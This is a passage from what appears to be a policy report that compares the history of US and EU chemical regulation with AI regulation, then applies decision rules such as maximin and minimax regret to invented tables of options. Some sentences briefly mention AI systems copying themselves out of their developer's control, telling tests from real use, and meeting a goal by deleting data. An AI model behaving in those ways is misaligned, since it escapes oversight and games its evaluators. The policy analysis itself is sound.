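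To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", which the agency took to require comparing costs and benefits extensively. It then had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. If another federal law could deal with the risk, EPA generally had to leave it to that law. A court would strike down the rule unless "substantial evidence" supported it, a stricter test than courts usually apply to agency rules.

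Exempting existing products means an agency reviews new ones first. There was some sense in this order, since no agency could review 62,000 chemicals at once and a new chemical is easier to stop because nobody depends on it yet. But it works only if the old products are eventually reviewed, and Congress set no deadline for that.

### The asbestos rule

Asbestos should have been among the easiest of the old chemicals to restrict. This fire-resistant mineral fibre causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1986 it concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. Its final rule, in 1989, banned almost all asbestos products in three stages between 1990 and 1996. EPA estimated that the rule would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of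 $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the rule aside in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges did not dispute that asbestos is toxic, but they objected mainly that EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action. TSCA lists the measures available to the agency, which range from a total ban through limits on particular uses to warning labels and record-keeping. The court read TSCA as requiring EPA to start with the mildest measure, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only after showing that the milder one would not reduce the risk enough. EPA had considered five options, but all of them were bans with different dates.

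The court also faulted how EPA counted the lives its rule would save. The agency added exposure estimates borrowed from similar kinds of work after the public hearings had closed, so manufacturers had no chance to challenge them. These estimates raised the expected benefit from 120 lives to 168. EPA had also left out the dangers of substitutes, although it had evidence from a study it commissioned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might be less safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. PVC, the most likely substitute for asbestos pipe, also posed a danger because its manufacture involves a known carcinogen.

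The cost per life saved was highest for bans that would save few lives. A ban on asbestos pipe would cost $128 million to $227 million and save about three lives, or $43 million to $76 million for each. EPA replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, when its calculation ended. This was probably true, because asbestos diseases take many years to appear, but the agency had not estimated how many. The judges held that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not justify unlimited costs.

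EPA might have done better with a narrower rule. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the agency expected to prevent, and the court called EPA's work on them the most impressive part of the case. Manufacturers were already fitting most new vehicles with asbestos-free brakes. If EPA had started with new vehicles and compared milder measures first, the court might have upheld the ban. Instead, the only bans to survive covered products that nobody was making, importing or processing when EPA issued the rule, so they kept old products from returning but took nothing off the market.

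By 2005 EPA had used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict five substances or groups: PCBs (oily compounds used in electrical equipment), aerosol propellants that damage the ozone layer, certain dioxin wastes, asbestos, and a chromium compound used in cooling towers. Congress had ordered the PCB restrictions in the act itself. The chromium rule, the last of the five, dates from 1990. A 2013 GAO report, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, still counted five, so EPA restricted no more existing chemicals under this power in the two decades after the court's decision.

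Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* attributes EPA's retreat to the ruling. But EPA had been slow before 1991 too, with five restrictions in about 14 years, and GAO found in 1994 that the act's legal standards were so high that they usually discouraged action. The ruling probably made an already difficult standard hopeless. If ten years of work and 100 studies could not support a ban on asbestos, the agency had little reason to try with a less well understood chemical. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long thought of the act as a "dead letter". The science was not the obstacle, since by 2009, as GAO told Congress, the European Union and several other countries had largely banned asbestos.

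### What EPA's experts ranked highest

While EPA was preparing the asbestos rule, it tried to rank all its work by risk, in an exercise much like the Delphi study of AI risks. About 75 of its senior managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems for *Unfinished Business* (1987). *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987), by the head of the office behind the project, explains the method. Four groups worked for about nine months, one each on cancer, other illness, ecological damage, and harm to things such as buildings and visibility. They judged the risk that remained under existing controls.

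The data were worse than the groups had expected. For example, they had reasonable information on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might also have qualified. They had to judge whether those 30 were typical or whether EPA had studied the worst ones first.

No problem ranked high on all four kinds of harm. The rankings also matched EPA's actual effort poorly, as these examples show.

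| Problem | Experts' ranking of the risk | EPA's effort | Public concern in polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Global warming | High for ecology and property | Low | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

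EPA's effort followed public opinion more closely than its own experts' views, and funding was shifting in the same direction. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991) reported that the agency's operating budget, adjusted for inflation, was the same in 1991 as in 1979, although Congress had added many duties. Spending under Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, was on course to rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 2000.

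A ranking by experts had little effect because earlier laws had already committed EPA's staff and budget. The main constraint, according to Morgenstern, was that the agency administered nine major laws, each with its own goals, and Congress held it to account for every goal it missed, even if it had been working on something more important. GAO notes that EPA also needed formal approval from Congress to move more than $1 million between programmes, even within a single budget line.

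The mismatch does not prove that EPA was spending badly. Industrial water pollution, for instance, looked like a small risk partly because the agency had spent years controlling it. Like the AI panel, the experts also left out how easily each risk could be reduced. Morgenstern says this omission made the work manageable and less threatening to the people doing it. He suspected that the first dollars spent on a neglected problem would do the most good, but nobody had checked. When outside scientists reviewed the exercise in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), their first recommendation was to aim for the greatest possible reduction in risk, which depends on how easily a risk can be reduced as well as how severe it is.

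Two of the neglected problems, consumer products and workers' exposure, involved chemicals that TSCA covers, although other agencies had the main responsibility for both problems. EPA's experts had therefore pointed towards work on existing chemicals four years before the asbestos decision made that work much harder.

### The reform of 2016

Congress rewrote the act in 2016, partly because many people had long thought that EPA lacked the authority to obtain information and control dangerous chemicals (Yen and Bowers 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). President Barack Obama signed the new law, the Lautenberg Act, on June 22 (EPA 2022). It removed the "least burdensome" test and required the agency to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and to weigh costs only when choosing the restriction.

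The other major change was that EPA now has to sort existing chemicals into high and low priority, evaluate the high-priority ones, and restrict any that pose an unreasonable risk. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes a seven-year limit for the whole process and a minimum of 20 chemicals under review. Twenty is about one in 3,100 of the chemicals on the market in 1979, so the law's effect depends heavily on which ones the agency picks. The first ten came from a list EPA had drawn up in 2014 and included asbestos, several industrial solvents, a flame retardant and a pigment.

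Progress has been slow. EPA began work on the first ten chemicals in December 2016 and had issued final rules on at least five of them by mid-2026. The rule on chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, came in 2024, 45 years after the agency's first notice on asbestos. In June, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) listed three of the ten as still needing final rules and 14 chemicals for which EPA had to propose rules. For example, EPA's status table shows that the agency finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020, proposed a rule in July 2024, and had not completed it by September 2026. EPA began evaluating another solvent, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, in December 2019 and did not reach a draft until July 2026. In all, 38 chemicals are at some stage of evaluation or restriction, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

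GAO found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that gaps in workforce planning had contributed to missed deadlines. Delays have also spread to new chemicals, whose reviews now routinely overrun the 90-day limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations* (2026).

The deadlines still did some good. Before 2016 nobody could sue EPA for failing to review most existing chemicals, because it had no duty to review them. Now a court has ordered it to complete ten evaluations by December 31, 2026, and on the last day of 2025 it announced that it had found unreasonable risks to workers from five phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible, the National Law Review reported. But a deadline doesn't determine what the agency concludes. During 2025 EPA began to reconsider some of its completed rules. It also proposed to leave some uses of a chemical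 out of its evaluations, according to a post on LexBlog.

The courts have not settled the new standard either. Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* (2026) noted that, as of January 2026, no court had ruled on any restriction made under the new process. The first two cases, on methylene chloride and asbestos, went to the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 rule. Both were still pending in June.

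### Data before sale in the European Union

The European Union started with a similar split between old and new chemicals. Its laws required companies to test new chemicals once sales reached 10 kilograms, but not the roughly 100,000 existing ones. A regulation known as REACH changed this in 2007. Companies now have to register each chemical they make or import in quantities of one tonne or more a year, and supply data on its properties, or they may not sell it. At ten tonnes or more, they also have to submit a safety assessment. When REACH was still a proposal, EU officials told GAO that it would shift the burden of proof from public authorities to companies.

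Unlike TSCA, which exempted existing chemicals with no end date, REACH gave them a grace period that ended in stages. Companies had to register chemicals by 2010 if they made or imported at least 1,000 tonnes a year, by 2013 for at least 100 tonnes, and by 2018 for at least one tonne. The 2010 deadline also applied to much smaller volumes of some of the most hazardous substances, such as known carcinogens.

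This order was also practical, because companies know how many tonnes they sell, so regulators could start without first settling which chemicals were the most dangerous. Tonnage is a crude guide to danger, since a chemical sold in small amounts can be very toxic, but the earlier date for known hazards partly corrected for this. Canada had chosen a method between the American and European ones. Its 1999 law gave ministers seven years to sort about 23,000 existing substances and identify those that needed closer study.

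Some EU chemical restrictions, including the asbestos ban, came from legislation older than REACH. Registering a chemical under REACH does not by itself restrict it, and regulators still have to check the data that companies produce about their own products. GAO warned that testing costs may discourage research, and suggested basing testing requirements on volume, as Canada and the EU did. About half of the new chemicals that companies reported to EPA never reached the market, so requiring tests only when a chemical goes on sale would cost much less.

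### Applying the chemical history to AI

The chemical case suggests that a legislature should consider who must supply the evidence as carefully as the size of the penalty. TSCA allowed EPA to ban a chemical, but the agency could hardly use that power because it had to build the case itself. An AI law could have the same weakness if it let an agency block unsafe models but required the agency to prove the danger with information that only the developer holds. The frontier-model laws in California and New York, which are closer to the first stage of REACH than to a ban, avoid part of this problem because their disclosure duties apply whether or not a regulator has shown a risk.

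An exemption for existing AI models would do less lasting damage than the one for chemicals, because developers replace their models every year or so, while asbestos stayed in use for decades. The main exception is open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A legislature would also have to define a "new" model, which is harder than identifying a new chemical by its molecular structure, because developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools after release. If an updated model kept its exemption, companies would have a reason to keep modifying old models. EPA faced a milder version of this problem when the uses of a chemical changed after its review. It required fresh notice of significant new uses for only about 570 of the 32,000 new chemicals.

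Deadlines for AI rules would probably work much as they did for chemicals. They would give courts and campaigners something to enforce but would not supply the scientists needed to do the work, so if a legislature sets many deadlines at once, the most serious risks may be addressed after simpler ones. The asbestos ban also shows why regulators need to consider substitutes. If a rule against one AI product sends its users to a less careful foreign supplier, part of the benefit is lost, and a court may expect the regulator to have considered that.

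The comparison with AI fails most clearly on testing. A chemical is the same substance today as it was in 1979, so a good study can stay useful for decades, and a laboratory can examine one substance at a time. AI test results go out of date quickly. At the pace Bengio and colleagues reported, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would grow more than tenfold in two years, the shortest time EPA officials gave for completing a single testing rule. Unlike chemicals, some AI models can also distinguish a test from real use.

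An AI regulator, however, has far fewer companies to deal with than a chemical regulator, since only a few build frontier models. GAO thought TSCA's chemical-by-chemical method was unlikely to reach more than the most serious risks. An AI law could instead regulate how each developer tests and protects everything it makes, and those duties would still apply when a new model replaced the current one.

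The asbestos court's treatment of unquantified benefits would obstruct AI regulation more than it did chemical regulation. EPA could estimate how many people asbestos would kill, and it lost partly because it stopped counting too soon. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for loss of control of AI, which has never happened. If a statute allows a restriction only when an agency can quantify benefits that are reasonable in relation to the costs, regulators will find it easiest to act on fraud and other familiar harms. They may never be able to act on a catastrophe whose probability experts cannot agree on, even if most of the public wants them to.

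## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing under uncertainty, some of which do not need the probabilities that experts dispute. These rules sometimes lead to different choices, and a made-up example shows why.

### Decision rules on one table

Suppose a legislature has three options. It can pass no rule. It can build information and capacity by requiring reports and funding expert staff to act on them. Or it can adopt strict licensing, requiring government approval before anyone releases a frontier model. The threat from AI may turn out to be mild. It may be serious in the way experts expect, for example because models help novices make biological weapons. Or it may be serious in a way that the licensing tests do not check.

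The losses below are invented numbers in arbitrary units. They include the cost of the rule as well as the harm from AI, so lower is better.

| Option | Mild threat | Expected serious threat | Another serious threat | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Information and capacity | 5 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 10 | 110 | 110 | 60 |

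Licensing does worst in the third future because the country suffers the harm and also pays for licences that did not prevent it.

The oldest decision rule, from the 1700s, is to choose the option with the best expected value. Here that means multiplying each loss by its probability and choosing the option with the lowest total. A legislator who gives the mild future a 95% chance and the other two 2.5% each gets an expected loss for capacity of 0.95 × 5 + 0.025 × 40 + 0.025 × 50 = 7. The same calculation gives 5 for no rule and 41 for licensing, so this legislator would pass no rule. A colleague who puts the three futures at 20%, 70% and 10% gets 80 for no rule, 34 for capacity and 26 for licensing, and would choose licensing. The two agree on every loss in the table, and their probabilities are closer together than those of real experts on AI catastrophe.

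Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) trace the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied it in 1950. The worst losses are 100, 50 and 110, so the maximin choice is capacity, at 50.

Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again capacity. An option's regret in a given future is its loss minus the lowest loss available in that future. The lowest losses are 0 in the mild future, 10 in the expected serious one and 50 in the third. Subtracting these from the losses for licensing gives regrets of 40, 0 and 60, so its largest regret is 60. The largest regret is 90 for no rule and 30 for capacity. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of these methods, interprets the largest regret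 as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for not choosing the best policy.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two rules give the same answer only in special cases. Suppose the table had a fourth future in which an AI disaster causes a loss of 500 whatever the legislature does. Every option would then have the same worst loss, so maximin would rank them equally. Minimax regret would still pick capacity, because a loss that is the same under every option adds no regret.

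### Which futures and losses to write down

Critics might persuade the legislature that capacity would do little against the expected serious threat, because officials would see the danger coming but lack the power to stop it. Raising capacity's loss in that future from 40 to 95 raises its largest regret to 85, so licensing becomes the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 60. The switch happens as soon as capacity's loss passes 70. Capacity remains the maximin choice, because its worst loss of 95 is lower than the other options' worst losses of 100 or 110. Whether capacity counts as robust therefore depends on the decision rule and on someone's estimate of how well officials would perform.

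Adding an option that is not itself chosen can also change which policy has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose capacity's loss stays at 95 and we add a fourth option, a rule aimed only at the third future, with losses of 100, 100 and 15. Its largest regret is 100, so it is not chosen. But it lowers the best available loss in the third future from 50 to 15, which raises licensing's largest regret from 60 to 95. Capacity's largest regret stays at 85, so capacity is chosen again. This is a serious defect if lobbyists help to write the list of options.

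Leaving out a future matters at least as much. Without the third column of the original table, capacity and licensing would both have a worst loss of 40, and licensing's largest regret would fall from 60 to 40, while capacity's would stay at 30. Licensing looks much safer if nobody has thought of the threat it would miss. Decision theory assumes that the decision-maker can list every possible future, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* acknowledges, so it covers only "known unknowns".

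*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that current analysis of AI catastrophes is limited mainly by the difficulty of identifying which catastrophes are possible. It attributes this partly to people's habit of inferring future dangers from past ones. It proposes that groups write detailed disaster scenarios and then estimate their likelihood and damage as an insurer would. The scenarios seem more useful than the estimates, since a scenario can add a danger that the analysis had left out, while the estimates bring back the probabilities that people dispute.

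Climate researchers have an easier task because they can calculate losses with models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) works out the best emissions policy under different models, measures the regret of each policy when another model is true, and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This method favoured faster cuts. Nobody has comparable models of AI threats, so each number in an AI table is a judgment.

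Sometimes a government can also choose a mix of options. The economist Charles Manski studied a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. Suppose treatment A has a benefit between 40 and 60, and treatment B between 20 and 100. Under maximin, everyone gets A, because its worst result is better. Under minimax regret, 60% of people get B and 40% get A, which limits the largest regret to 24. The largest regret would be 60 if everyone got A and 40 if everyone got B.

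American states with different AI laws are a rough version of this, which is one argument against federal preemption. The comparison is weaker for laws on frontier models than for laws on, say, hiring software, because a model released under one state's lax law can do harm in the others.

### Robust decision making as a procedure

Maximin and minimax regret choose from a fixed list of options, whereas robust decision making improves the list until it contains a policy that does acceptably well across many plausible futures. Researchers at RAND developed it after arguments in the 1980s about computer models of combat. When Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers had time to do the analysis before the fighting but declined, because they thought the models gave insight rather than predictions,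 and the sceptics questioned what that insight was worth. In robust decision making, analysts use models mainly to find out where a plan would fail.

Analysts and decision-makers begin by listing four things:

- the options
- the uncertainties that could affect them
- the measures of success
- one or more models of how the options and uncertainties produce results

The analysts then test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions that separate the futures where it meets its goals from those where it doesn't. People use the results to revise the options, and the analysts test them again. The parties can look for a decision they all accept without first agreeing on a forecast.

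A legislature could do a crude version of this by hand. If it could tolerate a loss of up to 50, capacity would be acceptable in all three futures of the original table, licensing in two and no rule in one. With a limit of 40, capacity and licensing would each be acceptable in two, so the limit needs as much debate as the losses. Capacity's largest regret is in the expected serious future, so the legislature might add a trigger rule that would start licensing only if government tests found the expected danger.

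Suppose the combined policy has losses of 8, 20 and 55. Its largest regret is 10, compared with 30 for capacity alone. The next round should test the new assumption that officials would detect the danger in time. If they missed it and the loss in the expected serious future were 45, the largest regret would be 35, and the legislature would do better without the trigger.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience as areas where RAND uses the method. Its use in AI policy does not seem to have gone much beyond proposals and scenario exercises. An online essay, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, recommends generating thousands of AI scenarios with existing software and designing policies that would cope with nearly all of them.

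*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes applying the approach to the safety policies that AI developers write for themselves. Those policies focus on preventing disasters and include little about how companies and governments would coordinate a response if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. The agency running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

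Mengesha argues for sharing plans partly because of experiments modeled on climate negotiations, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was. AI developers also disagree about where the danger begins, so the finding is relevant to them, though a laboratory game is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

Scenario exercises have gone further in practice. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts about an AI-generated virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends testing a proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and says that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail this test. Both methods can expose a bad assumption with little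 effort, but neither compares several policies across many futures.

Water planners can calculate how a reservoir would respond to a drought, but nobody has a tested model of how a licensing law would change the chance of losing control of AI. Analysts would have to vary the model itself as well as its inputs, and a legislator could reasonably ask whose assumptions went into the thousands of runs. For an AI law, the written list of ways each option could fail would probably be more useful than the computation.

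### Breakeven analysis

Breakeven analysis avoids estimating the probability of a harm. The analyst calculates how much harm a rule would have to prevent to cover its cost, and then asks whether the rule could plausibly do that. For a single large harm, the formula is:

breakeven cut in probability = cost of the rule ÷ size of the harm

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) put the net present social value of the British government's preferred option at minus £351.1 million, meaning that its quantified costs exceeded its quantified benefits by that amount. The rules would break even if they made a £100 billion disaster 0.35 percentage points less likely, or a £10 billion disaster 3.5 points less likely.

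*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) includes breakeven analysis among several tools for judging AI rules. Gibson and Tang think standard cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the potential harm may be close to existential. They also recommend stronger qualitative reasoning and a standard measure of regulatory risk, as in environmental policy. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution and treat a rule as an investment that they can later delay, expand, revise or abandon.

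The method works best when people disagree widely but are all on the same side of the breakeven point. In the original table, capacity is 5 units worse than no rule if the threat is mild and 60 or 50 units better if it is serious. If the two serious futures are equally likely, capacity breaks even with no rule when the chance of a serious threat is 1 in 12, or about 8%. People who put that chance at 20% and at 80% can therefore both vote for capacity over no rule without settling their disagreement.

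Very large harms make the test too easy to pass. Even if each life were valued at only £1 million, the death of 800 million people would be a loss of £800 trillion, and the British rules would break even by cutting the probability of that loss by 0.00004 percentage points. That is less than a two-hundredth of the sceptical superforecasters' estimate of the risk by 2030. Supporters of almost any rule could claim an effect that small, and nobody could check the claim.

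*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) discusses this problem as fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate every decision. One answer is to trust a very uncertain estimate less and rely more on what similar policies have achieved. In some models, a policy's expected value even falls as its supporters claim a larger payoff. Relying on past results seems right for rules with a poor record, but there may be few similar policies to compare with the first rules on a new technology.

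Expected-value calculations also become unreliable when extreme events are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins gives the example of climate change, where scientists estimated a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. Under a bell curve, nearly all of that 5% lies just above five degrees, but under a curve with a "fat tail", the chance of warming by more than ten degrees is over 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention.

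Phillips-Robins still wants agencies to start with cost-benefit analysis, but to treat the numbers as suggestive and support them with a qualitative argument. This would help an AI agency only if the courts accepted such arguments, and the judges in the asbestos case gave unquantified benefits little weight.

### The precautionary principle

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to postpone protection against serious harm. This allows a government to act but doesn't specify what it should do. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so nobody may go ahead with a potentially dangerous activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The EU's REACH regulation took a somewhat similar approach to chemicals.

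Companies and their allies often oppose the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", under which policymakers should consider how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two are compatible. That is plausible, but it suggests that the weak forms settle little, since a legislature could cite them to support any option in the table except, perhaps, no rule.

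Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, makes a stronger case for precaution. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that estimates of AI extinction risk have no sound basis and should not drive policy. Tokson, a law professor, replies that governments already act on risks they cannot calculate precisely, including pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. Tokson recommends maximin when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than waiting for more reliable estimates.

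Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction by splitting it into three parts that have precedents and multiplying their probabilities. They can use AI's record of overtaking people in particular fields to judge whether it will do so generally. To judge whether a more capable system would be misaligned, they can look at systems that pursued the wrong goal, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. They can then look at the species that humans have wiped out to judge whether such a system would wipe out humanity.

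The precedents are relevant, but multiplying the three probabilities doesn't narrow the range much. If each could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. So Tokson's better argument is that governments don't need to wait for a good estimate.

Maximin also does not always favour the stricter rule. In the original table, it rejects strict licensing, which has the worst outcome of all. Tokson's conclusion holds if regulation cannot itself lead to disaster. That is more plausible for the California bill Tokson praises, which would have set basic safety requirements, than for a licensing system that left a few companies in charge of a dangerous technology.

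The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that there are often dangers on every side, so the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Phillips-Robins, who reports the objection, writes, for example, that research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or cause it, and that AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity.

A defender of precaution could reply that these outcomes are not equally bad, because humanity can survive without a cure for a disease but cannot recover from extinction. This reply works if the forgone AI would only have provided cures, but it is weaker if that AI would have prevented a different catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic.

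Another reply is to use precaution only when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Phillips-Robins answers that policymakers can't avoid probabilities, because every choice is an implicit bet. A person who crosses the road has judged the risk to be small, even without putting a number on it, and a legislature that does nothing about AI has made a similar judgment. But a choice implies only a range of probabilities. A legislator who picks capacity over no rule acts as if the chance of a serious threat is above 8%, which could mean 9% or 90%. Phillips-Robins's argument is also weaker against a legislature whose members disagree than against one person who refuses to estimate.

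Precaution could also be limited to risks above some threshold of plausibility, as Tokson's word "nontrivial" implies. Without a threshold, maximin would reject a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious danger. Phillips-Robins says that setting the threshold requires probabilities, and that anyone who has them might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. A threshold does require probabilities, but they can be rougher than those a full cost-benefit analysis needs. A committee can apply a threshold of one in a thousand if it can judge that a risk is above that level, even if it cannot say whether the risk is 1% or 30%.

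The practical objection is harder to answer. No pandemic policy can rule out a pandemic, and no AI law can rule out a catastrophe. The worst case is then the same for every option, as with the loss of 500 that no policy could reduce, so maximin cannot rank them. A softer version of the principle calls for precautions without specifying which ones or how much to spend. Policymakers can therefore use the principle to answer people who want to wait for proof, but they need another method to choose between a reporting law and a licence.

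### Resilience across views of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both probability estimates and broad precaution as guides to AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They think neither of the sources of probability that the economist Frank Knight described, past cases and exact calculation, is available for AI risk. They also argue that restrictions need a justification that people with different beliefs can accept, so an unproven forecast is a poor basis for them.

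In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a compromise between their view and the fear of superintelligence will work, because some policies that help if one view is right do harm if the other is. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, which they call nonproliferation, could make a superintelligence easier to contain. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power and leaves many products dependent on one model and its flaws. Publishing models openly has the opposite effects.

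Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep working. They divide resilience policies into four groups:

- general protections for democracy, such as support for a free press and fair labour markets
- the groundwork for good policy, such as research funding, transparency requirements and technical experts in government
- direct defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
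- policies that spread AI and control over it, such as open model releases and competing regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies, meaning that they will help whatever happens with AI. This is looser than the technical meaning of regret. Capacity in the original table has a regret of 5 if the threat is mild and 30 if the expected serious threat arrives, because another option would have done better. Early-warning systems also cost money and use scarce experts who are needed for other work. "Low regret" would be more accurate, and is still a good reason to adopt these policies.

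The views conflict over the fourth group. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open releases and divided regulation might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they recommend pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course. A government that turns out to be wrong can merge its regulators later but cannot recall an open-weight model. Anyone who includes uncontrolled superintelligence among the futures they consider should therefore decide on open release separately from the rest of the resilience programme.

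People who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI often support the other three groups. The critical essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI deeply wrong but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, partly because defences must keep up as attackers gain stronger tools. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy. Their agreement, for such different reasons, is some evidence that these policies are robust in the ordinary sense.

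The case for resilience is weakest for the most extreme risk. Screening synthetic DNA orders would help stop a terrorist, whether or not the terrorist used AI, and it might block one route open to a hostile AI system. But a society cannot absorb or recover from a shock that kills everyone, so people who fear extinction will still want some prevention.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI would not prevent harm for long. Openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, they say, and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. They accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months could matter a great deal to a hospital repairing its software, so short restrictions and resilience may work better together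 than the essay suggests.

The same essay explains that governments have invested so little in resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. A legislature should include this difficulty in its table. If Congress passes a law on information and capacity but does not fund the staff, the loss from the expected serious threat may be closer to 95 than to 40, and at 95 the licence is the choice that minimises maximum regret.

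## When waiting has value and when it destroys options

In the last section's tables, a legislature chose an AI law once. But a legislature that declines to license frontier models this year can license them next year, so it is choosing between acting now and deciding later. Economists have studied that choice since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about forests, factories and pollution. Their results favour delay when the decision-maker will learn something by waiting and will still be able to act on it.

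### Forests, factories and pollution

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that analysts using ordinary cost-benefit methods approve irreversible projects too readily. A planner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it for farming next year, but nobody can bring back an old forest. The forest's value is uncertain, perhaps because nobody has checked its plants for useful medicines. Analysts usually replaced the uncertain value with its average and picked whichever option looked better, which ignored the chance to learn the value before deciding. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using a plan for a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris.

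The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit manual, gives an example in which a preserved forest yields 320 over two periods if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it at first and then clearing it yields 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a binding promise to preserve the forest is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190. A planner who waits can keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230.

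The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value, meaning the gain from learning before deciding, for someone who has kept the choice open. In the notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, it comes to this:

quasi-option value = expected value of the best choice made after learning − value of the best choice made before learning

The value of learning more before deciding can never be negative, because someone who learns nothing useful can make the same choice as before. This value exists even for someone who is not averse to risk.

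Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for firms in a 1994 book on investment. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 120 this year, and from next year on it will sell for either 180 or 60, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth 120 + 120 ÷ 0.1 − 1,000 = 320. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (180 + 180 ÷ 0.1 − 1,000) ÷ 1.1, or about 445. The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of postponing a project exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting.

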